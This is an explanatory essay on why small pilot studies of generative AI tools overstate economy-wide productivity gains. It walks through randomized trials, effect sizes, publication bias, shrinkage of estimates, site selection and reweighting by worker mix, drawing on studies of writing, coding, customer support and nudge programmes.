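# Why small AI productivity pilots overstate economy-wide gains

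## What a pilot study measures and what an economy-wide forecast needs

A pilot study estimates the effect of a tool or programme through a trial or early deployment among a limited group. In most pilots of generative AI, the software that writes text or computer code on request, workers have finished tasks faster with it than without it. A central bank or budget office needs to know how much more a whole economy will produce because of the tool. The pilot figure is usually larger than the economy-wide one, and the two can differ severalfold. Researchers in education, medicine and development economics found the same gap long before chatbots, when programmes that had worked in a few schools or villages had much smaller effects across a whole state. Forecasters can use their work to break down a pilot result and assess how much of the gain will remain when the tool is widely used.

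### The ChatGPT writing experiment

An early and much-quoted trial shows the problem. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through an online survey platform in January and February 2023. The group included marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that imitated their ordinary work, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. They earned $10, plus up to $14 more depending on the quality of their work.

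Between the two tasks, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to sign up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and allowed them to use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to go through a sign-up. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them.

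People without access to ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes to complete the second task. Those with access took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40 percent, and their grades were 18 percent higher. A third of them reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited, and those who did edit spent about three minutes doing so after pasting the text in.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the 40 percent figure is now historical. The experiment is still good to learn from because its design is clean and Noy and Zhang are frank about its limits.

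### Randomized trials and effect sizes

Their study was a randomized trial, in which chance decided who got the tool. The two groups should therefore be similar, on average, in skill, motivation and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the tool or from chance. When workers choose for themselves, the most motivated may adopt the tool first, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their motivation from the effect of the tool.

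Many studies state their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of the values lie within one SD of the average. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by that spread:

effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ SD

The 11 minutes saved in Noy and Zhang's study came to 0.75 standard deviations (SD), which implies an SD of roughly 15 minutes. Grades rose by 0.45 SD. Using SDs makes it possible to compare minutes with grades or with children's test scores, but equal gains can have different effect sizes. Among workers whose times varied twice as much, the same 11 minutes would be about 0.37 SD. Nobody can convert an effect in SDs into a percentage of output without the original averages and spread.

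Summaries of AI research often mix percentages for time saved with percentages for output per hour, which are different measures. A writer who needs 40 percent less time per text can finish 67 percent more texts in an hour (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67), provided there are more texts to write.

A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For time saved, Noy and Zhang's 95 percent interval ran from 0.55 to 0.95 SD, or about 8 to 14 minutes. That range accounts for chance among similar people doing similar tasks, but not for the possibility that other people in other jobs would gain much less or much more.

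### What the forecast has to measure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes two main measures of productivity, neither of which tracks the time spent on a single task, such as writing a press release. Labour productivity is output, adjusted for price changes, divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by labour and capital combined, so it rises only when the same inputs yield more.

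The two can part company. If firms buy a great deal of computing equipment, each hour of work has more capital behind it and labour productivity goes up, even if the economy has become no better at turning inputs into output. For this reason the economist Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), calls TFP the more direct measure. In the simplest version of the accounting,

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

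With a capital share of one third, a 3 percent rise in capital per hour adds 1 percent to labour productivity and nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). Forecasters have to state which of the two they are predicting. Noy and Zhang's result is closer to a measure of labour productivity, since they counted people's time and left out the cost of computing.

How much an 11-minute saving would raise a country's output depends partly on how much of the country's work consists of such writing. If it filled 3 percent of all working hours, saving 40 percent of that time would free 1.2 percent of the total, but only if everyone used the tool. Two months after the experiment, 42 percent of the people who had been offered ChatGPT reported using it in their job during the past week, compared with 27 percent of the others. Those who did not use it gave three reasons in about equal numbers: it was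 not useful in their job, they did not know about it or had no account, or their workplace did not allow it or made it hard to access.

An economy-wide forecast also depends on what happens to the saved time. Noy and Zhang paid by the task, so a participant who finished early could leave. An employee who finishes a press release early may start another, or may wait for a manager to approve the first. If press releases become cheaper, clients may order more, or they may already have all they want. Noy and Zhang note that they captured only the direct, immediate effect on workers and could not observe how firms and labour markets would adapt.

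The US National Academies' report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists what an estimate for the whole economy depends on: the share of the economy where the technology applies, the size of the effect there, bottlenecks, complementary investments, time lags, spillovers, differences between businesses, measurement problems, and change over time. A trial like Noy and Zhang's estimates only the size of the effect, for one kind of task.

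### Internal and external validity

Researchers call a study internally valid if the effect it finds is real among the people studied, and externally valid if that effect would also hold for other people, places and times.

The writing experiment has good internal validity. Its main weakness is that 11 percent of the ChatGPT group dropped out, compared with 6 percent of the control group. If the people who quit were those who struggled with the chatbot, the average for those who remained would overstate its benefit. Noy and Zhang addressed this by measuring how each person changed between the first and second tasks and by calculating bounds that allow for selective dropout, and the result held.

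Noy and Zhang themselves raised most of the objections to their study's external validity. Their tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which is what ChatGPT did best. Participants did not need to know a particular company's customers or get exact facts right, and a short prompt could describe the whole assignment. The bonuses rewarded fast, polished work, whereas an office worker hoping for promotion may have reasons to look busy. Noy and Zhang guessed that the direct effect in the real economy would be "somewhat lower", but they could not estimate how much lower from their data.

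Other studies have more realistic settings but weaker causal evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies software developers doing their real work at one company, which had set a public target for higher output. The tools were not randomly assigned, so the causal claim rests on the assumption that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Studying a real workplace also does not by itself ensure that the results apply elsewhere. This company was unusual in its enthusiasm for AI and put no cap on tool budgets, and the researchers advise reading their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

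The measured gain can depend on the setting. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 SD. The gain was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 SD in firms and 0.01 SD in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ reliably from zero.

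The evidence is clear enough that measured effects are smaller in firms (0.19) than in laboratories (0.73), but the ratio between them is too unreliable for a forecast to assume that a quarter of a laboratory gain survives in a firm. Only three of the studies took place in firms, so the 0.19 is very uncertain. The outcomes also differ. A laboratory study typically times one exercise, while field studies often count saved code changes, which probably vary far more from one developer to the next. Because the effect size is the gain divided by this variation, the same percentage gain would produce a smaller effect size in the field.

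### The "voltage drop"

If an experiment finds an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a city or country often should not expect an effect as large. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn From Experiments*, call this decline at scale a "voltage drop" and group its causes under statistical inference, the population and the situation.

Journals favour large and surprising effects. If many teams test similar ideas, the one that reports a striking success has probably benefited from chance, so its result is likely to overstate the true effect.

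A pilot's population matters because the people most likely to benefit are the most likely to volunteer, and researchers have reasons to seek them out. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) gives the example of fortified salt, which early studies found reduced anaemia and a later one found had no effect. The economists who ran the later study suspected that the early trials had succeeded because they concentrated on adolescent women.

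The situation, meaning everything about how a program is delivered, can change when the program expands, and class-size reductions in American schools show two ways this can happen. After a randomized trial of smaller classes in Tennessee gave promising results, the state gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes. The districts spent it on other things, average class size fell only from 26 to 25, and test scores did not improve. California reduced class sizes across the whole state at once, but had to hire many teachers without experience or full certification, which reduced the benefit.

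AI tools have one advantage over teachers, which is that the millionth user of a model gets the same model as the first. The scarce inputs are training, managers' attention and suitable tasks. A firm that buys AI licences seems closer to the Tennessee case, where an organisation takes the money and hardly changes what it does.

Scale can also lower costs or raise benefits. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues count both, and give the example of a school behaviour programme that became cheaper per school as states built up their own trainers. Some tools also become more useful as more people adopt them. "Voltage drop" is common, but a forecaster still has to ask whether it applies in each case.

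### The range of AI results

In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, Fruits and Stout (2026) review studies of writing, customer support, software development, accounting, law and translation, and report reductions in task time of 15 percent to more than 50 percent. They wrote for a policy centre that favours light regulation of AI, but the range is a fair summary of the favourable trials.

The "15 to 50" percent range mixes two scales. The 15 percent comes from customer-support agents who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, which means about 13 percent less time per issue. In a trial near the top of the range, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished an exercise in 55.8 percent less time. Measured as output per hour, the two gains are about 15 and 126 percent, a much wider spread than 15 to 50.

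The range also leaves out studies that found no gain. *What is the impact of AI on productivity* (Imas, 2026) covers these alongside the successes. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser and found no average change in revenue or profit.

The effects of AI measured so far across whole economies are much smaller than the gains in trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on aggregate US productivity growth to be small to date.

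### The order of work

A forecaster can get from a trial result to an economy-wide estimate in four steps, and the order matters.

1. Correct the estimate itself for luck and for selective publication, the tendency of large or significant results to reach print more often than small or null ones.
2. Adjust for the differences between the trial and wide use: which workers and firms took part, how well employers introduce the tool, how much of the saved time becomes finished output, how competitors, prices and wages react, and how the tools and the workplaces around them will change.
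3. Aggregate, by weighting the adjusted gain by the share of the economy's work to which it applies. The inputs matter enormously here. Acemoglu's forecast and that of Aghion and Bunel, both from 2024, use the same formula and reach very different conclusions, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains.
4. Check the answer against surveys of firms and national statistics.

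Each adjustment in the second step multiplies the gain by an adjustment factor. Even modest factors compound quickly, and five factors of 0.8 leave only about a third of the original gain. They therefore need care, because it is easy to discount for the same thing twice. For example, the customer-support study counted issues that agents resolved in their normal jobs, so it needs less correction for finished output than an experiment that timed the writing of a single press release.

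Factors can also exceed 1. A result from GPT-3.5 may understate what a current model can do on the same task, and Noy and Zhang noted in 2023 that newer versions got facts right more often. Their headline saving of 11 minutes is also too low for the people who changed their behaviour because they were offered ChatGPT, since it averages in people who didn't. A fifth of the ChatGPT group did not use it on the second task, while 10 to 20 percent of the control group used it anyway. Noy and Zhang estimate that the offer changed the behaviour of 60 to 70 percent of people. If it made no difference to the rest, it saved those it did affect about 16 to 18 minutes each. A forecaster who plans to multiply by the share of workers using AI should start from that larger figure to avoid counting non-users twice.

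## Correcting the published estimate before applying it elsewhere

A published result can overstate a tool's effect even for the people and tasks in the trial. Suppose a tool saves 10 percent of the time on some task, and many teams each run a small trial of it. Their estimates will differ by chance. The standard error measures how much they vary, and about two thirds of them will fall within one standard error of the true saving. If the standard error is 10 percentage points, some teams will find no saving and others will find 20 or 30 percent.

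Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a useless tool would produce such a result only about one time in twenty. Here that means a saving of at least 19.6 percent, nearly twice the true effect. About one team in six will find a saving that large by luck, and their results will average 25 percent. If journals publish only those results, anyone who averages the literature will conclude that the tool reduces the time needed by 25 percent, even if every team ran its trial properly.

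A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. These teams' studies have a power of 17 percent, far below the customary target of 80. If each team recruited eleven times as many people, the standard error would drop to 3 points, nine teams in ten would get a significant result, and those results would average 10.5 percent. Small samples bias the published average only when publication is selective, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out if all of them are published.

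A quick check for any single paper is to count the standard errors between its result and zero. Noy and Zhang's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.10 SD, so their saving of 0.75 SD is more than seven standard errors from zero. It would have been significant even with much worse luck, so selection on significance can hardly have inflated it. A trial at Google looks less secure. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that three AI features cut the time 96 engineers spent on a complex task by about 21 percent, but they describe their confidence interval as large.

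### Nudges in journals and in government

The clearest measurement of the problem comes from research on nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as sending a reminder or simplifying a letter, that don't alter people's options or financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials of nudges for government. One works with federal agencies and the other worked mainly with cities. Both recorded every trial, successful or not, and 87 percent of the trials had never appeared as papers.

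DellaVigna and Linos dropped the designs they could not compare, which left 126 randomized trials covering 23 million people. They compared these with 26 randomized trials from academic journals, drawn from two earlier reviews. The outcome in each trial was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccination or paying a fine.

| | Journal trials | Government trials |
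|---|---|---|
| Average rise in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median rise in take-up | 4.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

Selective publication appears to explain at least part of the five-sixths drop in the first row, so the drop does not measure how much of a nudge's effect disappears at scale. Nine of the journal papers had a best result between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just past the threshold for significance, and only two had one between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials show no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. Journals may have rejected some of the missing trials, and researchers may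 never have written up others.

Their models attribute between 66 and 77 percent of the gap to this filter, made worse by low power, and they summarise it as about 70 percent. In percentage points:

gap = 8.7 − 1.4 = 7.3

part due to selective publication = 0.70 × 7.3 ≈ 5.1

corrected journal average = 8.7 − 5.1 = 3.6

Most of the drop from 8.7 to 1.4 therefore comes from correcting for selective publication, which had inflated the estimate even for the places where researchers measured it, and not from the change in scale. Forecasters multiply factors, however, and in those terms the two steps are about equally large. Correcting for selective publication lowers the estimate from 8.7 to 3.6, a factor of 0.41, and everything else lowers it from 3.6 to 1.4, a factor of 0.39.

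Most of that remainder comes from differences in the nudges. Researchers writing for journals more often approached people in person, which worked better than a letter or an email, and more often redesigned the choice itself. Part of this is a scale effect, since a government may be unable to send someone to every door. Having academics on the team made no difference, as federal trials with university faculty raised take-up by 1.0 point, the same as federal trials in general. Another explanation, from *Scaling Nudges*, is that effects tend to be smaller among people who were unlikely to act in the first place and when researchers define the outcome broadly.

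DellaVigna and Linos also simulated what the government trials would have shown under academic conditions. With samples as small as those in the journals but every result published, the average effect stayed at 1.4 points. With the publication filter and the original large samples, it rose to 2.4. With both the filter and small samples, it reached 3.4, more than twice the original average.

The 70 percent figure is rough. It is based on 26 papers, and the lowest underlying estimate, 66 percent, has a standard error of 26 points. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) put the corrected journal average at 3.2 points and concluded that publication bias could account for the full difference. The factor of 0.41 is also unsuitable for AI trials because it describes a literature in which the typical study could not reliably detect an effect below 6 points and most true effects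 were smaller than that. An AI trial with a large, precisely measured effect needs much less correction, and a small trial that barely reached significance may need more.

### Shrinking a single result

Forecasters often need to correct a single striking result. The standard method is shrinkage, which moves the result part of the way towards the forecaster's best guess before seeing the study. That guess is the mean of the prior, whose standard deviation (SD) describes how widely the true effects of comparable tools vary.

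weight = prior SD² ÷ (prior SD² + standard error²)

corrected estimate = prior mean + weight × (study result − prior mean)

If the prior for time saved has a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, and a small study finds a saving of 40 percent with a standard error of 20 points, the study's weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. The corrected estimate is 10 + 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 16 percent, so the adjustment factor is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4.

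A more precise study needs less correction. With a standard error of 5 instead of 20, the weight would be 0.8 and the corrected estimate 34 percent. The prior matters just as much. Someone who thinks AI tools vary widely and sets the prior SD at 20 would give the original study a weight of 0.5 and get a corrected estimate of 25 percent.

If the prior is sound, this calculation already corrects for the significance filter. Among all studies that find an effect of 40 percent with that standard error, the true effects average 16 percent, whether or not studies with smaller results were published. A forecaster who has shrunk a result should therefore not discount it again for publication bias. Other faults still need a separate correction, such as when a team measured ten outcomes and reported only the best one, or when the control group secretly used the tool.

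Finding a sound prior is the hard part. The ideal source is a complete record of trials of similar tools, including the failures, such as the nudge units had. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median academic predicted 4.0 points and the median nudge practitioner 1.95, but the actual average was 1.4. The academics had probably extrapolated from the journals. More than half of the practitioners had run at least five field experiments, compared with 18 percent of the academics, so more of them had probably seen experiments fail.

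No such record exists for AI tools, so the next best source is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The forecaster has to correct its average for selective publication first, or the formula will just pull one inflated number towards another. The prior's SD should be the spread of true effects between studies, which can stay large however many studies there are. It is easy to confuse this with the standard error of the average, which becomes very small once there are enough studies.

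### What the AI meta-analyses found

The broadest pooled estimate comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), which collected 45 papers on coding, customer support, advertising, legal work and other tasks. Results from 41 of the papers could be expressed as percentage changes in productivity, giving 1,161 estimates. The median was 14.7 percent, but a minority of very large results pulled the mean up to 26.2 percent. About one estimate in six was zero or negative.

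The preferred pooled average is 16.7 percent. It gives more weight to precise estimates and accounts for how estimates from the same paper tend to be similar. Twenty of the papers state a percentage gain in their abstracts, and those gains average about 33 percent, so anyone who reads only the abstracts will start from about twice the pooled figure.

Coupé and Wu tested for publication bias by checking whether imprecise estimates were larger than precise ones. If true effects are similar, the two groups should have the same average unless imprecise studies are published mainly when they find large effects. The test fits a line through the estimates against their standard errors and uses the value at a standard error of zero, which represents a perfectly precise study, as the corrected average. That value was 7.4 percent, less than half the uncorrected average. When they used the square of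 the standard error instead, the corrected average stayed at 16.7 percent.

Coupé and Wu prefer the squared version because, in theory, the bias should not grow in a straight line, and they conclude that there is little evidence of a major problem. But the straight-line version fits better by the measure they use to choose among their other models, so a range of 7 to 17 percent seems a fairer summary than 17 alone. If the range is read as output per hour, it corresponds to about 7 to 14 percent less time per task, so a prior mean of 10 percent of time saved is reasonable. This conversion is approximate because the pooled figure mixes speed with quality. With the other study characteristics set at their averages, Coupé and Wu estimate a gain of about 22 percent for measures of quantity and 8 percent for measures of quality, though the difference could be due to chance.

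The choice of estimate greatly affects forecasts. Coupé and Wu point out that Acemoglu's 2024 forecast used a gain of 27 percent, the average of only two studies. The forecast is proportional to that gain, so using 16.7 percent instead would lower the result by 38 percent, and using 7.4 percent would lower it by 73 percent.

Maier and colleagues, who found an average effect of 0.33 SD for programmers, also report that the true effects vary between studies with an SD of about 0.47. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would slow programmers down in roughly a quarter of settings. A forecaster can use this average and SD in the shrinkage formula. A new programming study that found 0.80 SD with a standard error of 0.30 would get a weight of 0.71, which would reduce its estimate to 0.66 SD.

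The tests for publication bias disagree. Less precise studies reported larger effects, a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance. But a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added none. Maier and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect real differences between studies. Laboratory experiments tend to be small and showed the largest gains, which would produce the same pattern even if no null results went unpublished. A forecaster who already discounts for moving from the laboratory to the workplace should not add a full discount for this pattern.

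Study quality may matter too. The studies that Maier and colleagues rated at lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 SD and the others averaged 0.50, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pooled average hardly changed as they added studies in order of publication from 2022 to 2025. They suggest this means better models may not be the main source of gains. The data don't establish this, because a running average changes slowly and the later studies differ from the earlier ones in many ways besides the model.

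### Perceived and measured speed

Many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking users how much time they save. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, compared such answers with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

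Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but the tasks had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38 percent.

The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. People can report fairly accurately how long a job took, but to estimate how much time AI saved, they also have to guess how long the same job would have taken without it, which they never observe.

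A bigger survey does not remove this bias. If ten thousand people each overestimate their saving by 40 points, their average will be 40 points too high with a tiny standard error, and the shrinkage formula will give that average nearly full weight. Someone with only self-reports must subtract a guess at the bias and widen the standard error to reflect how poor the guess is. The guess will be poor because METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

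METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value gains can differ because AI leads people to take on extra tasks that are quick but unimportant, such as building an interactive data dashboard that a researcher could have managed without.

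Even the lower figures seem too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to review public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR recommends that AI companies question managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff, though executives have also overstated gains. In a review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

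The measured slowdown needs shrinking too, because it is a surprising result from 16 people. Its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, which implies a standard error of about 9 points. Combining it with the earlier prior, which had a mean of 10 percent of time saved and an SD of 10 points, gives a corrected slowdown of about 5 percent.

The published estimate is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result is statistically significant.

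Selection probably pushed the estimate down in this trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Because the keenest users and the most suitable tasks were missing, METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound. It now thinks AI probably speeds up experienced open-source developers, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 trial is therefore no longer good evidence that current tools slow programmers down.

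In November 2026, METR published its most recent work in this area, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. This is a broader measure than the time developers save on a task, because how fast one company's models improve also depends on computing power and staff, so the two should not be averaged together.

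## Adjusting for which firms, workers and tasks were studied

Even after correction for luck and selective publication, a trial's result describes only the firms, workers and tasks in that trial. If the places that test a programme first are those where it works unusually well or badly, their results will be a poor guide to its effect elsewhere. Economists call this site selection bias. More trials do not remove it if the same kinds of places keep volunteering. Measuring it requires many trials of the same programme, some early and some late, and hardly any programme has had that many.

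### Ten early sites and 101 later ones

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found such a programme in the American electricity industry. Opower posts letters to households on behalf of their electricity supplier. Each letter compares the household's use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggests ways to cut it. Suppliers could easily withhold the letters from a randomly chosen control group, so nearly all of them did. By February 2013 the programme had been through 111 randomized trials at 58 suppliers, covering 8.6 million households.

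The letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6 percent of households opted out in the first year, so poor delivery cannot explain much of the difference between places. This makes the letters a better test of site selection than a training course.

Allcott used the first ten trials to forecast the average saving in the 101 that followed. The early data covered 508,000 households and included characteristics such as house size, type of heating and how each home's use compared with its neighbours'. Allcott made one forecast by adjusting the early result for each characteristic that affected savings, and another by giving more weight to early households that resembled the later ones.

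| | Electricity saved in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites | 1.7% |
| Forecast for the next 101, adjusting for each characteristic | 1.92% |
| Forecast for the next 101, reweighting households | 1.67% |
| Actual average in the next 101 | 1.26% |

The later sites saved about three quarters as much as the first ten, which gives an adjustment factor of 0.75. The two forecasts would have overstated a nationwide programme's first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

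Adjusting for the household data made one of the forecasts worse. Only 12 percent of the early homes had electric heating, compared with 36 percent of the later ones. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more, so the adjustment raised the first method's forecast by 0.24 points. The adjustment was reasonable, but the later sites also differed in ways the household data did not capture, and those differences mattered more.

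Allcott identified some reasons why early trials of the energy-saving letters saved more than later ones. Suppliers tended to start with heavy users, who have more to cut, and then extend the letters to everyone else. Each new trial by the same supplier saved 0.09 percentage points less, on average, than the one before. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded residents adopted the programme sooner and responded more. Profit-making suppliers mostly waited for results from elsewhere and for stricter conservation rules, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to the letters.

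Only the focus on heavy users was deliberate. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 suppliers to sign up the first ten, and went ahead with whoever agreed. AI companies probably recruit pilot customers in much the same way.

The suppliers' measurable characteristics explained just under a third of the decline between early and late sites. The rest is unexplained, so a forecaster cannot expect to fix the problem by adjusting for visible differences between a trial site and other sites. Replacing randomized trials with weaker studies in more typical places does not help either, because before-and-after comparisons at a site predicted its savings less accurately than randomized trials from other sites.

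### Keen participants and narrow outcomes

A trial's participants may also be more motivated than the wider population. *Scaling Nudges* examines this in 123 randomized trials with more than 20 million people, using the share of the control group who acted without a nudge as a rough measure of motivation. Effects grew as that share rose to about 30 percent, then shrank as it rose further. A reminder won't persuade most people in a group where hardly anyone acts unprompted, because they are unwilling, and few people are left to persuade when nearly everyone already acts.

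The same researchers went back to a trial of text messages that reminded 187,134 patients of a Californian health provider, UCLA Health, to get a COVID-19 vaccination. The measured effect depended heavily on what they counted:

- Vaccinations at UCLA Health within four weeks rose by 2.8 percentage points.
- Vaccinations anywhere in California within four weeks rose by 1.0 point.
- Vaccinations anywhere in California within eight weeks rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

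Most of the extra patients vaccinated at UCLA Health would otherwise have had the vaccine somewhere else or a few weeks later. The reminder still did some good, since earlier vaccination helps in a pandemic. But a forecast of statewide coverage based on the 2.8 would have been off by a factor of five or more.

Academic trials tended to have more eager participants and measure narrower outcomes than government trials. In this collection, their effects were 5.7 points larger on average, and the gap fell to 3.0 points after the researchers adjusted for both differences. That comparison did not correct for selective publication, so a forecaster who has already made that correction should not apply the whole reduction as well.

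AI trials can have the same fault. Suppose a company gives half its support staff a chatbot and counts the tickets they close. If the staff with the chatbot close more by taking the easy ones from colleagues, the trial will show a gain even though the department closes no more tickets than before.

### Which firms run trials

No AI tool has had anything like 111 comparable trials. The closest equivalent is a set of three randomized trials of GitHub Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined their results, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested the 2022 and 2023 versions of Copilot, which suggested code as a developer typed. Developers who adopted it completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.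 A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting it.

The separate estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, with standard errors of 13, 19 and 43 points. They are too imprecise to show whether the effect really differed between firms. The pooled figure gives more weight to precise estimates, so Microsoft has about 64 percent of the weight and the manufacturer only 6 percent. Microsoft also owns Copilot, which makes its developers a poor sample of the world's programmers, although they did not necessarily gain more than others would have.

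Accenture abandoned a fourth trial in 2023 after layoffs removed 42 percent of the participants. Among those who stayed, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Cui and colleagues reasonably left this trial out of their main result because they had no record of who in the control group used Copilot during the first months. Including it lowers the pooled gain from 26 to 21 percent.

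Firms that adopt AI early also tend to be larger, younger and more productive than other firms. How this affects the size of their gains is unclear, because nobody has compared early and late adopters of an AI tool as Allcott did for the letters.

Opower's factor of 0.75 is therefore the best-measured starting point for a result from volunteers, although it comes from a very different programme. For an AI trial at one or two willing firms, a range of 0.6 to 1.1 seems sensible, but this is a judgement. The range excludes any loss from poorer delivery, which needs its own adjustment. It should be closer to 1 if the forecaster corrects separately for the mix of workers and tasks, because an unusual mix is one reason a firm's result may not apply elsewhere.

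### Novices and experienced workers

The mix of workers is easier to correct for, because several studies report results by workers' experience. The most useful is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the customer-support study behind the 15 percent figure. It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, and 1,636 of the agents eventually had it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

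Gains varied widely around the 15 percent average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output and a small drop in quality. Even among agents of similar skill, those in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

The way the assistant was trained probably explains this. Its developers used the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, so its suggestions gave beginners something close to an expert's advice but repeated methods the experts already used.

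Call centres always have many beginners because staff turnover is high, at about 60 percent a year by industry estimates. The average gain there is therefore likely to be larger than in an office where people stay for a decade.

The employer's managers also chose who got the assistant first. Agents who eventually received it were resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Without an adjustment for differences between agents, the gain would have appeared to be 24 percent.

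Microsoft's developers showed a similar pattern. Newer developers raised their output by 27 to 39 percent, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8 to 13 percent, although the difference could be due to chance. Newer developers were also more likely to try Copilot (82 percent did, compared with 72 percent of longer-serving developers), so an average across users gives more weight to those who gained most.

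Novices do not always gain more. Cui and colleagues cite a study of entrepreneurs in which the most productive benefited most. The adjustment must therefore use evidence on the occupation in question or a very similar one.

### Reweighting a result

Reweighting means taking the gain for each group in the trial and averaging again with the shares that apply elsewhere. With two groups,

average gain = (share of novices × novices' gain) + (share of others × others' gain)

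Suppose a tool raises novices' output by 30 percent and everyone else's by 5 percent. If 40 percent of the workers in the trial were novices, the average gain there was

(0.40 × 30) + (0.60 × 5) = 15 percent

In an industry where only 15 percent of workers are novices, it would be

(0.15 × 30) + (0.85 × 5) = 8.75 percent

The adjustment factor is 8.75 ÷ 15, or 0.58, so the forecast falls by about two fifths even though the tool works as well for each kind of worker as it did in the trial.

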